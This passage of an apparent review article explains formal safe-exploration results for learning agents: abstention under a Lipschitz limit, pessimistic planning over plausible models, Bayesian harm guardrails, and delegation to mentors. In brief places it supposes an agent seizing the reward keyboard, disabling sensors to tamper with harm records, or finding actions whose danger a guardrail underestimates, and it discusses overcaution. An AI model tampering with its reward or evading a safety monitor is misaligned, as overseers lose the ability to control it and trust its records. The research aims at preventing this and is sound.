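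Distance from a reference point, the origin, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that the reward changes by at most L points per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If L is 2, committing in a situation 3 units from the origin can lose at most 6 points.

The first impossibility result is about agents that commit before checking how unfamiliar the situation is. Suppose the situation's distance from the origin is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1/2 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing earns 1 point minus the distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they start by trying every action once. Waiting a fixed number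 of rounds before first committing without checking does not help. But the result requires an infinite average distance. If no situation is more than 10 units from the origin, committing loses at most 9 points.

The second result shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every situation is T units from the origin, and committing always earns 1 point in one possible world but loses LT − 1 points in another. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits has a regret of 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least 999 in the second. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it commits, so, as with Kosoy's pair, it cannot do well in both.

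Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, divides the region into small cubes and follows three rules:

- Outside the trusted region, always abstain.
- Inside, commit in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful.
- Once a cube has proved harmful, abstain there for good.

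For T = 1,000,000 and situations described by a single number, the radius is 13.8 and the region contains about 2,800 intervals, each 0.01 wide. The agent explores freely within this region because it assumes each interval is good until the evidence shows otherwise. It can do this because it knows in advance that, with L = 1, no attempt loses more than about 14 points.

Ignoring constants, noise and logarithms, expected regret is at most

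T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first term comes from exploring inside the region, and the second from good opportunities that the agent may miss outside it. Since the distribution is fixed and the radius grows with T, the probability in the second term goes to 0, and so does the average loss per round, though this can take a long time. In the example with distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the agent abstains because a situation is unfamiliar in one round out of 16 when T is a million, and still in one out of 32 when T is ten million. The average loss also falls more slowly when it takes more numbers to describe each situation. The first term is T^(2/3) with one number per situation, but T^(11/12) with ten, which is close to T.

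The most important assumption is the Lipschitz limit on how quickly reward can change with distance. It lets the agent work out the worst possible result of an action without trying it, which Kosoy's agent cannot do. Without this limit, a catastrophe could lie right next to the origin. The agent also needs the safe option of abstaining, but that option alone would only let it stay idle forever.

Many physical dangers break this limit. A robot ten centimetres from the edge of a pit is safe, but it falls if it moves ten centimetres further. A designer can describe the edge with a very large L, but this makes the guarantee very weak. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real rewards may not be smooth, that conditions may drift over time, and that their algorithm must be given L in advance.

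The agent also becomes bolder as its horizon T grows, because it can make up for larger losses. Liaw and Plaut concede that in their model the agent can recover from any single loss, however large, if T is large enough. They suggest that later work consider inescapable traps.

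## What happens when an agent plans for the worst plausible world?

Liaw and Plaut's agent can explore because it knows in advance how much it could lose in an attempt. An agent that doesn't know this can plan for the worst world-model it considers plausible. Deciding which models to count as plausible is difficult, because almost any action ends in disaster in some conceivable world.

### The worst of the likely models

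Cohen and his co-author Marcus Hutter designed an agent that ranks its world-models by how strongly it believes in each. Starting from the top, it keeps models until their combined belief exceeds a share β, and ignores the rest. It then looks for

max over π of min over ν of V_ν(π)

where ν is any of the models it has kept and V_ν(π) is the long-run value of policy π if ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each model the agent averages over chance in the usual way. It takes the worst case only across models.

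Suppose an agent has three models and assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A risky action is worth 0.9 in the most likely model, 0.6 in the next and 0 in the last, while a safe action is worth 0.5 in all three.

| Rule | Models considered | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 3 | 0.852 | Risky |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | Risky |
| β = 0.95 | 2 | 0.6 | Risky |
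| β = 0.98 | 3 | 0 | Safe |

The agent's choice changes at β = 0.97, the combined belief in the two likeliest models. With a fixed λ, a large enough reward can make up for any harm, but β does not set a trade-off of this kind. At β = 0.98, raising the risky action's value in the likeliest model from 0.9 to 1 does not change the choice, because the worst case is still 0. At β = 0.95, the agent ignores a 3% chance of getting nothing, so a designer who worries about rare disasters has to set β very close to 1.

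The agent's caution also changes with evidence, even when β stays the same. If the agent sees something that is half as likely under the third model as under the other two, its belief in that model drops from 3% to about 1.5%. The two most likely models now cover more than 98%, so even the agent with β = 0.98 takes the risk.

Other work on worst-case planning chooses the models differently. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) explains that most methods start from one estimate of the transition probabilities and include every model within a certain distance of it. This is mathematically convenient, but the designer can't control exactly which alternatives count as plausible. Cohen and Hutter object that such methods need a roughly correct estimate for every state, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. Somebody has to have observed those failures to get that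 estimate.

### Why not consider every possible disaster?

An agent could go further and plan for the worst possible outcome. Matthias Heger proposed this in 1994 for known environments, and others extended it to unknown ones in 1998. Cohen and Hutter report that Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

If every route through a warehouse has some chance of a crash, however small, then the worst outcome of every route is a crash, and a robot that considers only worst outcomes has no reason to prefer a wide aisle to a narrow ledge. Gaskett's own method was less pessimistic. It values an action as if, at each later step, the agent will take the worst available action with some probability and the best one otherwise. If the best next action is worth 10 points and the worst 0, a 10% probability of taking the worst gives a value of 9 points.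 Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the problem by averaging over chance within each model and dropping the least likely models.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about events that have never happened before, including harms that nobody has listed or even knows how to define. One example would be a robot shutting off the sprinkler system in a warehouse, if no robot had ever done so and the designer had never thought of forbidding it.

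The agent's beliefs include a doomsday model, which matches the true model exactly until somebody shuts off the sprinklers, after which every reward is 0 forever. While the sprinklers stay on, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. The agent's belief in the doomsday model therefore remains a fixed fraction, c, of its belief in the true model.

The agent's combined belief in the models it ignores is less than 1 − β. If its belief in the doomsday model is greater than 1 − β, it must keep that model. Shutting off the sprinklers then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value. If no policy has one, the agent hands the decision to a mentor.

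The remaining danger is that misleading observations make the agent lose faith in the true model, and in the doomsday model along with it. Cohen and Hutter limit this with a standard inequality about fair bets. If the true model generates the observations, 1 divided by the agent's belief in that model does not rise on average. The chance that the belief ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is therefore at most one in twenty. If the chance were higher, an investor could expect to profit from a stock whose price does not rise on average, by buying it and selling if it ever grew twentyfold.

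Together these steps give the theorem. With w for the agent's initial belief in the true model, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

The mentor may still cause it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. At β = 0.999 the formula gives 0, which is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a stronger belief in the truth. If this raises w to 0.5, β = 0.9975 is enough.

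In practice, the designer knows neither w nor c. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c of about one in a million. Even with w at 0.5, 1 − β must then be below 0.000000025. The agent's beliefs must also add up to 1, which limits how many events one value of β can cover. At β = 0.99995, a 95% guarantee requires an initial belief of at least 0.001 in the doomsday model, so at most 1,000 models can qualify. The designer doesn't have to name the harms to use the theorem, but it protects best against harms that are simple to describe.

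This caution also applies equally to good and bad events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to shut off the sprinklers, or to find a better way to stack shelves if one of its models predicts disaster from that too.

### What pessimism costs

The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter's broadest class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, so they consider the assumption harmless. But nobody can run an agent that reasons over such a class. Their approximate algorithm has to consider every possible history up to its planning horizon. At γ = 0.99, with an error of at most 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ histories even with two actions and two possible responses to each.

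A smaller class is easier to compute with but less likely to contain the truth. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the safety, but their proof does not cover such approximations.

Pessimism also discourages exploration, even where mistakes do little harm. Suppose the agent with β = 0.98 can try the risky action for one step and return to the safe one if the result is worse. In the third model the agent gets 0 for that step and 0.5 from then on, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.495. This is slightly less than the 0.5 it gets by staying with the safe action, so it refuses, although it is 97% sure that the risky action is better. If the agent can tell the models apart only by trying the risky action, its beliefs never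 change and it refuses forever.

Doomsday models also slow the agent down. For example, a model might predict that every reward will be 0 from step 1,000 on, whatever the agent does. At step 1,000, every action then has a worst case of 0, so the agent has to call the mentor. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so the next reward refutes this model. They prove that such false alarms eventually stop.

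Cohen and Hutter suggest judging the usefulness of a 99% pessimistic agent by how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. They hesitantly answer "very often", which would leave the agent room to outperform people. However, the sprinkler example needed a β much closer to 1 than 0.99. In a post about the design, Cohen adds that greater pessimism would require more observations before the agent starts acting and would almost certainly make it less likely to exceed human performance. He says it is not clear to him how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough.

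### A guardrail based on the most alarming credible theory

The same reasoning can produce a safety check for an agent that someone else has built. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the chance that a proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Unlike the pessimistic agent, the guardrail needs a definition of harm, but the definition can be ambiguous, so theories may interpret it differently.

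They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If most members are wrong, the average of their estimates can be far too low, but the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's, as long as the member who holds that theory is still on the committee.

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to three theories, under which an action's chance of harm is 0%, 0% and 40%. The weighted average is 1.2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% allows the action if it uses the average and rejects it if it uses the highest estimate.

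Bengio and colleagues exclude a theory as far-fetched if belief in it makes up less than a share α of the combined belief in it and all likelier theories. The third theory's share is 3%, so the guardrail includes it at α = 0.02 and drops it at α = 0.05. Lowering α makes the guardrail more cautious, as raising β does for the pessimistic agent.

The guarantee holds only while the true theory stays in the set, so α must be low enough that misleading evidence is unlikely to push the theory out. By the inequality about fair bets, the chance that belief in the true theory ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If δ is 0.05 and this belief starts at 0.01, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Setting α below 0.0005 therefore gives at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays in the set and the guardrail never underestimates the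 danger of any action.

A larger α can fail, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent starts with 1% belief in the true theory and 99% in its only rival. The first observation has a 5% chance under the true theory and is certain under the rival. If it occurs, belief in the true theory falls to about 0.05%, and it stays there if the two theories make the same predictions about all later observations. A guardrail with α = 0.001 would then drop the true theory permanently, and the rival might predict that a deadly action is harmless.

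A low α allows many theories into the set, up to 2,000 at α = 0.0005, and the guardrail rejects any action that is too dangerous under even one of them. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since a simple theory can fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action gave a random reward around its own average, and the episode ended in an explosion if a single reward exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at the expected average reward of the best action, so an action with that average had about a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

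The agent did not know the rule behind the rewards and started with equal belief in 1,024 possible rules. A 95% guarantee therefore needs α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The results over 10,000 episodes depended strongly on α:

- With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. There were few explosions and little reward, even with a looser limit on harm.
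- With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Reward was higher up to a point, until early explosions began to reduce it.
- With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse.

The guardrail was therefore clearly more cautious than simple averaging only where it also stopped most useful work.

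Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

A loose limit on risk is unsafe even when the risk estimate is perfect. One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory and allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, and the agent still died often. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

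*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this with separate limits for single answers and for a whole deployment. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by α or more. Here α is a limit on added risk, not a share of belief. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 10% to 18%. A second threshold applies to the increase over the full deployment, and the theorems limit the chance that training produces a predictor that exceeds it.

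All these guardrails need good estimates of belief, which Bengio and colleagues hope to get from neural networks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes their larger plan, Scientist AI, which is to train a system from scratch to explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. In principle, this system could check the actions of any agent, however it was built. But a neural network's estimates contain errors, and an agent that proposes many actions might learn to find ones whose danger the network underestimates.

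### Theories that the evidence cannot separate

Keeping several theories can also help when the agent is unsure what its reward means. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one theory the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as the operator reports their satisfaction honestly.

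Cohen and Hutter argue that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which theory is right. Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 under both theories, and control of the keyboard is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second. If the agent thinks the theories equally likely and can return to honest work, a brief experiment is worth nearly 0.85 on average. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories judges the experiment by its worse case, which is worth slightly less than the 0.7 from honest work, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as informal motivation.

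Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to records of harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the sensors record it. With a low enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories while the sensors work. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to disable a sensor. After a successful attempt, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong, because the data now match what the sensors record rather than what happens.

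### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) show that a practical program can become cautious because it is uncertain about the reward, without a penalty designed for the task. They train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same examples, each starting with different random initial weights. The networks agree in familiar situations and tend to disagree in new ones.

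The program repeatedly draws N of these networks, averages the k that give its current policy the lowest rewards, and improves the policy against that average. This approximates CVaR over reward hypotheses, with k/N as the share of worst cases. In the three-model example, averaging over the worst 10% of belief gives the risky action a value of 0.42, so an agent using CVaR refuses it. Averaging over the worst 20% gives 0.66, so the agent accepts it. An unlikely model therefore counts less as the share grows, instead of counting fully or not at all.

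In the first experiment, the program learned to label handwritten digits. It earned 1 point for a correct label, nothing for a wrong one, and always 0.25 for asking for help instead. The experimenters then showed it pictures of clothes, which it had never seen. A program that used a single network's predictions asked for help less than 2% of the time. With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious program asked up to 29% of the time when it computed one policy for all the pictures, and 89% when it computed a separate policy for each picture. When shown handwritten letters, the cautious program with separate policies asked for help 68% of the time, and the letters it did label were ones like "o" and "s" that resemble digits.

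This caution had little effect on familiar digits. Each program labelled between 96.9% and 99.4% of them correctly, and even the two most cautious asked for help less than 2% of the time.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then made the safe choice less obvious. In one task, label 0 earned 1 point if correct and lost 0.22 if wrong, while label 9 earned 10 or lost 1.22. Random guessing lost 0.1 points on average with any label, but the high labels were riskier. When shown clothes, the cautious programs chose lower labels. In another task, help was available only when a signal was on, and asking at other times lost 1.22 points. When the signal was on, the cautious programs asked for help much more than the others did. When it was off, they never asked and chose lower labels instead.

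Considering worse cases made the program ask for help more only when it had enough experience. When the experimenters added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits for training, there was no such effect, because the program had not yet learned that help was reliable. With 10% of the digits, the effect was stronger than with all of them. An agent that knows very little may therefore be less cautious than one that has learned which of its options are safe.

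A driving simulation tested plans over many steps. Cars earned a point for each square they moved forward and lost points for leaving the road or hitting obstacles, which appeared only beside the road during training. When obstacles appeared on the road, the ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. They slowed down because some of the networks predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would be as bad as hitting one beside it. If every network had predicted that such collisions were harmless, the cautious policies would have had no reason to slow down.

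The method still requires a designer to choose k and N, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues have tested it only on small problems. It also assumes the agent already knows how its actions change the world, so the networks can give different estimates of how bad it would be to fall into a pit, but they can't capture uncertainty about whether the pit is there.

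## Can asking for help replace dangerous experiments?

A robot that cannot tell whether a passage contains a pit can ask someone who knows. If the warehouse foreman takes the controls at the entrance, the robot can learn about the pit by watching where he drives, without risking a fall. In several designs, a mentor acts in the agent's place when the agent is unsure that an action is safe, and the agent learns from the mentor's choice and its result.

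A single request for help can be very valuable. In Kosoy's pair of worlds, one of two actions leads into a trap. An agent with a mentor who knows which one loses nothing, because the action the mentor takes must be safe.

An agent that always asks is exactly as safe as its mentor, but the mentor does all the work. The designer therefore has to balance harm, reward and the number of requests. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and requests as separate objectives, and want both to grow more slowly than the horizon. They note that a designer could combine the two into one objective, but that the right weight is unclear.

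### Delegating doubtful actions

Kosoy calls her method delegative reinforcement learning. The agent knows how much reward each state gives and starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each hypothesis combines a world-model with a guess about how the mentor behaves. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plan the best policy for it. Keep this policy for an interval of T steps.
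2. Before each action, check whether the mentor would never take that action there under some surviving hypothesis. If so, delegate the step to the mentor.
3. Update its beliefs from the new state and, after delegating, from the mentor's action.
4. Drop every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cut-off, η.

The check in step 2 makes sense only if the mentor's behaviour is a guide to safety. Kosoy requires the mentor to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and takes the best long-term action with a probability above ε. The second condition is easy to meet. In a row of slot machines with no traps, a mentor who picks machines at random is sane. In an earlier version, where only the mentor could see the reward, the best action had to be the mentor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a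 Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes that requirement and lets the agent see the reward.

Suppose the robot starts with 50% belief in each of two hypotheses, "open" and "pit". Under "open", the passage is safe and the foreman uses it on one trip in five out of habit, while under "pit" he never uses it. When the robot draws "open", it plans to go in, but "pit" is still on the list, so it delegates. If the foreman goes in, that refutes "pit", and the robot uses the passage from then on. It now earns 90 points a trip, more than the foreman's average of 82.

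Each time the foreman takes the known route instead, the robot's belief in "open" falls a little. With η at 0.01, the robot drops "open" and stops asking after 21 such refusals.

### What the cut-off does

A higher η means fewer requests but a greater risk of discarding the true hypothesis. If the passage is in fact open, there is a 0.9% chance that the foreman still refuses 21 times in a row, and the robot then gives up the short cut forever. At η = 0.1, the robot gives up after 10 refusals, and the chance of this mistake is 11%. At η = 0.001, it gives up after 31 refusals, and the chance is 0.1%.

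Here the mistake only loses the robot 10 points a trip, but if misleading evidence made an agent drop a true hypothesis about a trap, it could walk into the trap. Kosoy shows that the probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses at η = 0.01. She keeps the cut-off anyway because it lets the agent take calculated risks. An agent that had to rule out every danger completely might never stop asking for help.

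The agent eventually stops asking for help because each request is informative. It delegates when at least one hypothesis with a probability of η or more predicts that the mentor sometimes takes the planned action, and another predicts that the mentor never does, so watching the mentor helps it decide between them. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, and each request removes on average an amount proportional to ηε. The expected number of requests is therefore at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

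To get a regret bound, the designer lowers η as the horizon grows. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all future steps. Kosoy proves that regret then grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and that the number of requests is very likely to stay within a fixed multiple of H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times as large, the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth and the bound on requests grows tenfold.

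These bounds matter only at very long horizons. The regret bound contains a factor of about N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and the theorem's unknown constant set to 1, the bound is no better than the worst possible regret until H exceeds about 32 million steps. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not show it. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to fix the discount factor in advance.

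### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that trying everything is dangerous, then designed Mentee for environments with no such limits on size. Mentee starts with beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act.

At each step, Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for the next m steps, for every m. The more information it expects per step, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. The probability of deferring also depends on estimates from the last few steps, so the agent has a chance to complete a long stretch of mentoring once it has begun. When it doesn't defer, Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

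The value of watching the mentor declines with experience. Suppose the mentor repeatedly pulls a lever, and the agent starts out knowing nothing about its chance of paying out. The agent can expect to gain about 0.28 bits from watching the first pull, but only about 0.007 bits from the 101st.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and that Mentee's long-run value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. If Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible when its initial uncertainty is finite. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what both the mentor's policy and its own would earn, so it would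 notice if it were doing worse and change its policy.

Mentee was tested in the 10 × 10 gridworld where the three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than all three agents and more than its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The rate of deferral declined slowly, and the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a square that dispensed reward.

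The comparison with the other agents is uneven, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew the traps. Mentee did better than a randomly moving mentor, which is stronger evidence for the design. But its initial beliefs made unknown squares look dangerous, so a reward-maximiser had good reason to leave them to the mentor. With more optimistic beliefs, Mentee might have walked into a trap by itself.

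Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the agent as a whole is safe, because it may generalise badly while pursuing reward. One reason is that Mentee treats its beliefs about the mentor and about the environment as independent. If the mentor always steers around a square, Mentee learns about the mentor but not about the square. Kosoy's agent learns about the square too, because each of its hypotheses covers the mentor and the world together.

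### Handing over when things look bad

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter fills this gap by planning for the worst plausible world and calling its mentor when every policy looks bad. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler way to do this. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its agent also treats a large negative reward, −L, as possible. After a long period of good rewards, the agent's model implies that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring −L.

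The penalty L acts much like the weight on a safety term. Suppose the agent's current work earns a certain 0.5 per step, while a new scheme might earn 1 per step or lose L per step forever. The agent tries the scheme only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below about 0.5% when L = 100, or about 0.05% when L = 1,000. If even the best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the prediction improves.

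Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event that a short program can recognise ever happens, it will first happen while a mentor is in control. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one does not weaken as the true environment becomes more complex. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, and learns to do about as well as the best of several mentors at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

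These random handovers become rarer, but very slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the proof, a handover around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the next begins about 100 steps after it ends, so the mentor is still acting about 70% of the time. Around step one billion, the mentor still acts about a quarter of the time.

### Catastrophe as a product of survival chances

Plaut and colleagues give up reasoning over world-models and start from the chance of surviving. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened so far. Its chance of getting through all T steps is then

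μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The agent aims to keep this product close to the mentor's. It never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

An ordinary regret guarantee is too weak for this purpose. It requires only that the average loss per step goes to zero, so the total loss can keep growing. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps. Over 100 steps, the risk is 10% a step, and the agent has a 0.003% chance of surviving. Over 10,000 steps, the risk falls to 1% a step, which makes the average loss ten times smaller, but the agent is even less likely to survive.

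Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A risk of 1/T^1.5 per step would achieve this, with a total risk of about 10% over 100 steps and 1% over 10,000. An agent built for a longer task has to be more careful from its first step, though its accumulated risk still rises as it runs.

Having a mentor is not enough to let an agent avoid dangerous experiments. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's policy may be so irregular that no number of examples lets the agent predict the mentor's next action. The positive results therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple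 enough to learn.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The agent also needs some way to carry advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor took an action in state s′, then taking it in state s adds at most

L · (distance between s and s′)

to the risk that the mentor would run in s. If L is 0.1 per metre, copying what the foreman did half a metre away adds at most 5 percentage points of risk.

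The algorithm begins with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and improves through requests at random times. The agent then compares each prediction with its record of earlier requests made in unfamiliar states:

- If the mentor took the predicted action in a recorded state within a distance ε of the present one, the agent takes it too.
- Otherwise, the agent asks, copies the mentor's action and adds it to the record.

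Suppose ε is half a metre and the robot predicts that the foreman would drive on. If he drove on at a recorded spot 30 centimetres away, the robot drives on. If he turned back at the only recorded spot within half a metre, the robot asks.

A wrong prediction then adds a risk of at most Lε, because the agent takes an action that the mentor took in a state at most ε away. The total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions. Reducing ε lowers this risk but requires more requests. If n numbers describe a state, the number of requests needed to cover a region with recorded states is proportional to 1/εⁿ. Halving ε doubles that number when n is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when n is 10.

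Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so the total added risk goes to zero while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help still shrinks. The agent does not need to know L, but it must measure how far it is from each recorded state.

Local generalization, like the Lipschitz limit on rewards, seems to fail at the edge of a pit. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the patient would not treat spots of 3 and 3.1 mm as similar. This is reasonable, but the agent then needs to know where the dangers are to judge which situations are similar.

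### From staying safe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a guarantee about avoiding catastrophe also ensures useful work. The agent never sees the survival chances, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the same behaviour has to meet the guarantee for every set of survival chances that satisfies local generalization. For some of these sets, standing still is catastrophic, so a robot cannot meet the guarantee by never moving. To meet it for all of them, the agent has to stay close to its mentor in every way that matters.

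The proof divides the agent's regret for reward into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, judged by what the mentor would earn in each. The other measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the total regret for catastrophe. Because that total shrinks as T grows, the regret for reward grows more slowly than T.

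The resulting theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class of limited complexity.
- The environment does not concentrate its next state too heavily on a few possibilities. (For some especially simple policy classes, this is unnecessary.)
- The agent sees the whole state and can measure distances between states exactly.
- The effects of actions satisfy local generalization.

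Under these assumptions, regret compared with the mentor and the number of requests both grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The agent does not need resets, prior knowledge of the dangers or a way to undo its mistakes. It can also handle infinitely many states, which Kosoy's agent cannot. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind.

The algorithm's weak point is the number of requests it makes. When each state is described by one number, the random checks alone produce about 32,000 requests in a million steps. With ten numbers, they produce about 534,000, so the agent asks the mentor for help on more than half the steps, and the share is still 28% after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. They suggest giving the agent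 recorded data at the start so that it does not have to cover the whole state space with requests.

### Mentors who err or take too long

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues don't require a perfect mentor, but their agent inherits the mentor's risk. If the mentor has a 5% chance of disaster over the whole task, the agent's chance can be about the same.

Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to the mentor's mistakes, because she assumes that the mentor never enters a trap. The DeepMind researcher Tom Everitt questioned this in an early version, in which the mentor only favoured better actions and so could enter one. The definition of sanity rules this out by assumption, but real people make mistakes. Suppose the foreman once drives along the ledge through inattention, with a 1% risk of falling, and doesn't fall. The robot then discards every hypothesis under which he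 would never use the ledge. It now treats the ledge as safe, and if the ledge is quicker, the robot may use it on every trip until it falls.

Experiments with flawed experts also give mixed results. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared learning methods that can consult an existing controller, the expert, during training. They gave all the methods the same learning algorithm and ran each one 50 or 100 times per task. They then made the experts worse by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. No method was best throughout. One method did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was already nearly as good as reinforcement learning could get. Methods that let the expert act early in training collapsed when it was badly tuned, because they learned from the poor data it produced. These experiments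 measured performance, not catastrophes, but they suggest that a designer should know how good the expert is before choosing how the agent uses it.

In all these models, the mentor acts within the same time step as the request, but real mentors take time to respond. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to respond, so the agent would have to ask before it reached the unfamiliar situation. Liaw and Plaut point out that a capable mentor can also be too expensive to provide at scale, so they study agents that abstain instead.

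### Dangers the mentor cannot see

A mentor could also supervise by blocking dangerous actions as the agent proposes them. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution where it works, because it barely interferes with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but they doubt that it works in complex environments. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise one if an agent proposed it. A mentor who doesn't recognise the sequence may have no reason to block any single action in it.

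A mentor who takes over only needs to know something safe to do. Ebtekar and Cohen give this as an advantage of their agent, which hands over control because a situation is new, whether or not anyone has identified the danger. But the agent has to hand over in time. If it has already moved thirty of the crates, the foreman is left with a stack he has never seen and may not know how to take down safely. Kosoy's definition requires the mentor to be sane in every state, including any that the agent's own actions have created.

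### Better ways that the mentor never uses

An agent that relies on a mentor may also keep the mentor's bad habits. The designs differ in how much they allow the agent to improve:

- Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only to predict its mentor. It does not use the rewards it receives, so it has no way to discover that the mentor's method is poor.
- Kosoy's agent can choose the best of the actions that its mentor sometimes takes. It becomes nearly optimal if the mentor occasionally does the right thing, like the foreman who uses the passage on one trip in five.
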